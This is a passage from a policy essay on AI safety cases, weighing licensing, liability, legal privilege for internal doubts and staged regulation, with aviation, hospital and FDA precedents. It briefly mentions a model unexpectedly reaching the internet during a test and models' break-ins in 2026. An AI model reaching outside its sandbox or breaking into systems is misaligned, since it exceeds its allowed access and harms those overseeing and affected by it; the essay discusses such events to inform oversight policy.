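A company licence with conditions would combine many of the advantages of licensing companies and licensing individual models. The regulator could approve a developer's security, testing and procedures for changing models, then require a separate safety case only when a model crossed a capability threshold or the developer wanted to publish its weights. The developer would need permission for that model, but could go on fixing its filters without asking again. Most of the review work would go to the few decisions that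 could lead to serious or irreversible harm. The regulator would still have to check the threshold tests, because a developer that wrongly reported a model as below the threshold could otherwise avoid submitting a safety case.

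## Using one safety case for several purposes

A developer that needs a licence, must publish a report and could face a lawsuit will probably write one safety case and adapt it for each. But a passage that helps one reader can hurt the developer when another reads it.

### One case over a year

Suppose the developer of version 2 finishes its safety case in October 2026. The red team wrote all its attacks in English, so the claim about the filters covers only English. A safety engineer reviewing the draft writes in a note that she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the filters work much worse in Korean, and proposes a three-week test. The directors approve the release without the test. In April 2027 a man who writes to the model in Korean gets enough help to start an outbreak, and 60 people fall ill.

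| Date | Who reads the case | What they want from it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | The directors | A short account of the risk and the most serious doubts |
| November 2026 | The public | Claims they can understand and compare with other companies' |
| November 2026 | The EU's AI Office | The full reasoning, and the conditions under which it would fail |
| October 2027 | The victims' lawyers | Every draft, the names of people who had doubts, and the precautions the company rejected |

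Some of these conflicts are easy to manage. The directors can read a summary with the full case attached, and the public version can leave out details that would help an attacker. Engineers want to keep the case up to date, while a court needs to know what the developer believed on the day of release. The developer can meet both needs by saving a dated copy whenever it makes a major decision.

The engineer's note is much harder to deal with. The directors and the AI Office need to see it because it describes a weakness they might otherwise miss. For the victims' lawyers, it is close to proof that the company knew about the danger and released the model anyway. A company lawyer who reads the draft in October might suggest replacing the note with "testing focused on English". That wording is true, but a busy director could read it without noticing a problem.

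### Why a company might prefer a vague document

Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the damages would be $10 billion. Suppose also that the note would raise the victims' chance of proving negligence from 40 to 80 per cent, and that it leads staff to make extra checks, which cut the risk by 30 per cent.

| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of disaster | 10 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |
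| Expected harm a year | $10 million | $7 million |
| Developer's expected damages a year | $4 million | $5.6 million |

Society gains $3 million a year from the note, but the developer's expected legal bill rises by $1.6 million. Because the note doubles the chance of losing in court, it saves the developer money only if it cuts the risk by more than half.

Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that thorough documentation lowers liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers. Their argument is plausible for a developer that writes down a doubt and then resolves it. If the company had run the Korean test and fixed the filters, the note would be excellent evidence of care. The note is dangerous because the company did nothing about it. When the engineer wrote it, nobody knew whether the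 directors would act.

Strict liability would remove much of this conflict, because the note would then reduce the developer's expected damages from $10 million to $7 million, the same saving as society's. The developer might still fear punitive damages, which American courts can add when a company has behaved especially badly.

American law already gives companies some protection. Claimants generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, although many courts admit the investigation that led to the improvement. A company can also ask its lawyers to commission the frankest analysis, so that attorney-client privilege covers it. The privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. It is also hard to combine with outside review, because most federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily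 shows a privileged document to a government agency can no longer claim privilege against anyone else.

### Accident reports that courts cannot use

Aviation officials once faced a similar problem. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) recounts that the US Department of Commerce began investigating air accidents in 1926 and published a few full reports. Airlines objected, so the department switched to releasing only a table of accident statistics. Officials feared that detailed reports would help people sue the airlines and that pilots would stop talking to investigators. After a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, investigators issued several conflicting explanations that they had to retract.

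In 1934, Congress compromised by requiring the government to publish a report on the probable cause of every fatal crash but barring the report's use as evidence in court. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) now investigates these crashes, and the U.S. Code still bars the use of any part of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

Claimants can still use much of what the investigators learn. Since the 1960s, courts have mostly let lawyers use the separate factual reports and kept out only the board's opinion on the probable cause. In its rules, the board stated that it did not object to lawyers using the factual reports (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Claimants can also hire experts to do their own analysis.

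The line is less clear when the board puts facts and conclusions in one document. Rosa describes a 2013 case in which the families of six dead fishermen sued the boat's owners. The court barred the families' expert from mentioning any facts or conclusions based on the board's combined report. Mondaq's *Federal court strikes NTSB report and expert opinion that relied on it* describes a similar ruling in a helicopter company's case, where one side had argued that it relied only on factual findings. A protection for AI documents would need to keep test results separate from opinions about them, or claimants could lose the use of both.

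It is hard to know how much the 1934 bar has improved safety, because aircraft, training and regulation all changed as well. The bar also doesn't cover an aircraft maker's own safety analysis from years earlier, because it protects the report that the NTSB, an independent public body, writes after an accident. A similar bar for AI would protect an official investigation of the outbreak, but the victims could still demand the developer's safety case.

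### Reporting near misses

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme in 1975 and soon had NASA collect the reports, because people were more likely to admit mistakes to an agency that could not punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA removes names and other identifying details, and that the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement.

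Someone who reports within 10 days can also escape a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, did not show that the person was unqualified, and came after five years without another violation. The FAA can still record that the person broke the rules. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached. The scheme limits the FAA's actions, but it does not stop an injured passenger from using other evidence.

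People trust the system. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA 2012) reported that it had received a million reports in 36 years without a breach of confidentiality. The system's director said the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from doing anything unnecessary during critical parts of a flight.

But regulators have to act on what people tell them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Price (2026) told the NTSB in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that several reporting systems had together received an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described problems similar to those behind the crash, such as helicopters flying too high. Few of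 the organisations involved knew about the data.

The US National Transportation Safety Board counted 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the FAA could have used the data "any time", according to FlightGlobal. An AI regulator could likewise receive hundreds of frank safety cases and fail to use them if it had nobody to compare them. Even protected staff may keep quiet if their managers dislike bad news. Price testified that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

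### Legal privilege for hospital safety records

American hospitals have stronger protection. Under a 2005 law, set out in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, if a hospital analyses a medical error for an approved patient safety organisation and reports the analysis to it, claimants generally cannot demand the analysis or use it in court. A judge can allow its disclosure in a criminal case after examining it privately and finding that it contains material evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. Employers may not punish staff who report problems in good faith.

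The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, or anything the hospital keeps separately. An injured patient can therefore find out which drug a nurse gave and when, but usually not what the hospital's reviewers later thought of the decision.

The results have been disappointing. The US health department's inspector general examined the programme in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025). In 2008, when the organisations began work, 27 per cent of hospital patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered some harm, compared with 25 per cent in 2018. Of the 44 organisations that reported working with hospitals, only three sent data to the national database in 2022. Some hospitals don't trust the privilege, partly because state courts have interpreted it differently.

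Harm rates depend on many other things, so these figures do not show that the privilege is useless. An earlier review found that nearly all the hospitals working with such an organisation considered it valuable. But privilege alone did not produce the national learning that Congress wanted. HHS OIG also heard from patient advocates who feared that hospitals were reporting errors just to keep them secret from patients' families, though it did not establish whether this was happening.

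### Would similar protection suit AI?

Each scheme would treat the engineer's note about Korean differently.

| Model for the protection | What it would protect | Could the outbreak victims use the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigations | An official finding about what caused the outbreak | Yes |
| Near-miss reports | The engineer's report to a neutral body, and perhaps her company from a fine | Yes, if the company has its own copy |
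| Hospital safety records | A critique prepared for an approved outside reviewer | Probably not, if she wrote it only for that reviewer |

Copying the rule on accident investigations would be fairly safe. An official body could explain what went wrong without deciding the lawsuit, and the victims would still have access to the developer's documents.

A near-miss reporting system would suit events such as a model unexpectedly reaching the internet during a test, although reports would be hard to keep anonymous. The United States has thousands of pilots but only about five frontier laboratories, so a description of an unusual failure might identify the company. The aviation scheme also protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas AI regulators mostly punish companies. A law might therefore have to protect companies from fines for honest mistakes they report quickly, as well as protecting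 employees from dismissal.

Full privilege on the hospital model would be a bad fit for a safety case. A patient has a medical record that shows roughly what happened, but the outbreak victims have no equivalent. The safety case is the main record of why the company released version 2. If it were privileged, the victims might never find out whether the directors had rejected the Korean test to meet a launch date.

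A narrower privilege would be better. It could cover only the reviewers' criticism, leaving the test results, the final case and the directors' decision open to claimants. But claimants would still learn of the doubt if the directors' minutes recorded why they refused the Korean test, and if the minutes left that out, the privilege would hide the most important fact in the lawsuit. Any protection strong enough to reassure the company's lawyer will probably keep something useful from the victims.

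The best compromise may be to protect written doubts from use in court only if the company acts on them. For example, a law could keep a critical note out of a negligence trial if the developer sent it to the regulator within 10 days and ran the relevant test within 60. If the directors ignored the note, the jury would see it. Some lawyers would still soften the draft, since they could not be sure the directors would act. But the company would have a reason to deal with the problem, which it wouldn't have if every critical note were secret forever.

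### One document under several laws

The same safety case may have to meet requirements in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. A developer can prepare one master version and take from it the parts each jurisdiction requires. California's SB 53 lets developers include the information required for a transparency report in a larger document, so a published safety case could serve as the report if it contained all of that information.

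California will also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules for reporting serious safety incidents, but not for transparency reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements at least roughly as strict. The developer must then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard counts as breaking California's rules.

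The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer refer to information it has already given the AI Office instead of repeating it. A developer can also write one report for several models if readers could not understand one model's risk assessment without those of the others. A report written for California does not automatically satisfy the code.

The master version therefore has to meet the strictest rule on each point. For version 2, that means using California's wider definition of catastrophic risk and giving the reasons and safety margins that the EU requires. Working from one master version also has a legal advantage, because a developer that called the same risk "uncertain" in its EU documents and "very low" in its California documents could have trouble defending the second statement as honest.

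Sending the full safety case to an official does not necessarily make it available to victims. Kierans and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office access to internal documents but gives claimants no such right. In California, some of the reports that developers send to the state are exempt from public-records requests. Claimants can still ask a court to make the developer hand over its copy.

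A federal law could reduce the number of readers a safety case must satisfy, or add one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state duties, so a developer could have written mainly for the federal regulator. The revised bill and the other two serious bills in Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place, so the developer of version 2 would probably have to satisfy the federal government as well as the states. Congress could cut the extra paperwork without weakening state law by telling officials to accept the same master document and ask only for any information it lacks.

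### What approval does to a later lawsuit

If a regulator accepted the safety case and version 2 still caused an outbreak, the developer would cite the approval in court as a defence. American law on drugs and medical devices shows that this defence can succeed or fail depending on how Congress writes the statute and what the regulator checked.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. The Supreme Court ruled that the patient could not sue under state law over a design or label that the FDA had approved. Federal law barred states from adding to the federal safety requirements, and the court counted negligence law as such an addition. Patients can still sue if the maker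 broke the federal rules and state law gives them a matching claim.

The court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the FDA's review was less thorough. The FDA had mainly checked that a pacemaker was similar to one already on the market, a kind of review that took about 20 hours. It had not decided that the design was safe, so the patient could sue.

Prescription drugs get a full review, but approval usually doesn't block a lawsuit. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let her keep her damages even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The court reasoned that the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission and that Congress had not barred such claims. It later said that a drug maker using the FDA's decision as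 a defence must show that it fully informed the agency about the danger and that the agency would not have allowed the warning.

The reasoning in the drug cases fits version 2 better. Its developer can improve the filters at any time without permission, so the developer should remain responsible for doing so. The requirement to inform the regulator fully would also encourage developers to be candid, because one that had left out the Korean note could not easily claim that officials had accepted the risk.

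A statute modelled on the device rules would be more dangerous. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue a company for deceiving the FDA to get a device cleared, because punishing such fraud was the agency's job. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could hide the note, win approval and be safe from victims' lawsuits unless the regulator discovered the deception. If Congress wants approval to limit liability, it should make that protection depend on full disclosure and let victims challenge the protection.

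European law gives less weight to approval. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but meeting the required standards is not enough.

### Starting with information and adding powers later

Governments can introduce these uses in stages. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases for frontier models, without the power to penalise them or restrict a release. Officials would gain practice at reviewing cases, and the government would add enforcement powers only if there were evidence that future models posed serious risks.

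If five developers each released a new model every three months, the regulator would see 20 safety cases a year and could learn what a good one looks like before having to reject any. It could also turn common good practice into fixed rules for less advanced models. For example, after reading several cases like the one for version 2, it might require developers to test their filters in every language the model supports. Buhl and colleagues warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, which is another reason to practise first.

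The remaining uses could then follow in this order:

1. Developers send the full case to the regulator and publish a summary. Protection for doubts that they promptly report and test begins at the same time, because otherwise the regulator would be learning from documents that lawyers had already thinned out.
2. Independent reviewers examine the cases for models that cross a capability threshold, and the regulator publishes the standards they use.
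3. Developers need permission to release those models.
4. Lawmakers consider whether approval should limit liability. This should come last, because victims should not lose rights on the strength of a review process that nobody has tested.

Ordinary negligence law would apply throughout.

The main objection is that AI may improve faster than the regulator gains its powers. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 100-fold during a two-year trial period. Congress might then take another year or two to pass a second law, and by then companies would have had time to build their businesses around not needing permission.

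There is also a good argument that Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks and the break-ins by several companies' models in summer 2026 are the evidence Buhl and colleagues wanted to wait for. They also argue that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can make an adequate safety case, but a regulator that can only read the cases cannot enforce that.

Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by passing all the powers at the start and delaying the date when some of them take effect. From the first day, the regulator could have an emergency power to stop a release. The licence requirement could begin on a fixed date, or earlier if any developer's model crossed a stated threshold. For the earlier start to work, the regulator would also need the right to repeat developers' threshold tests.
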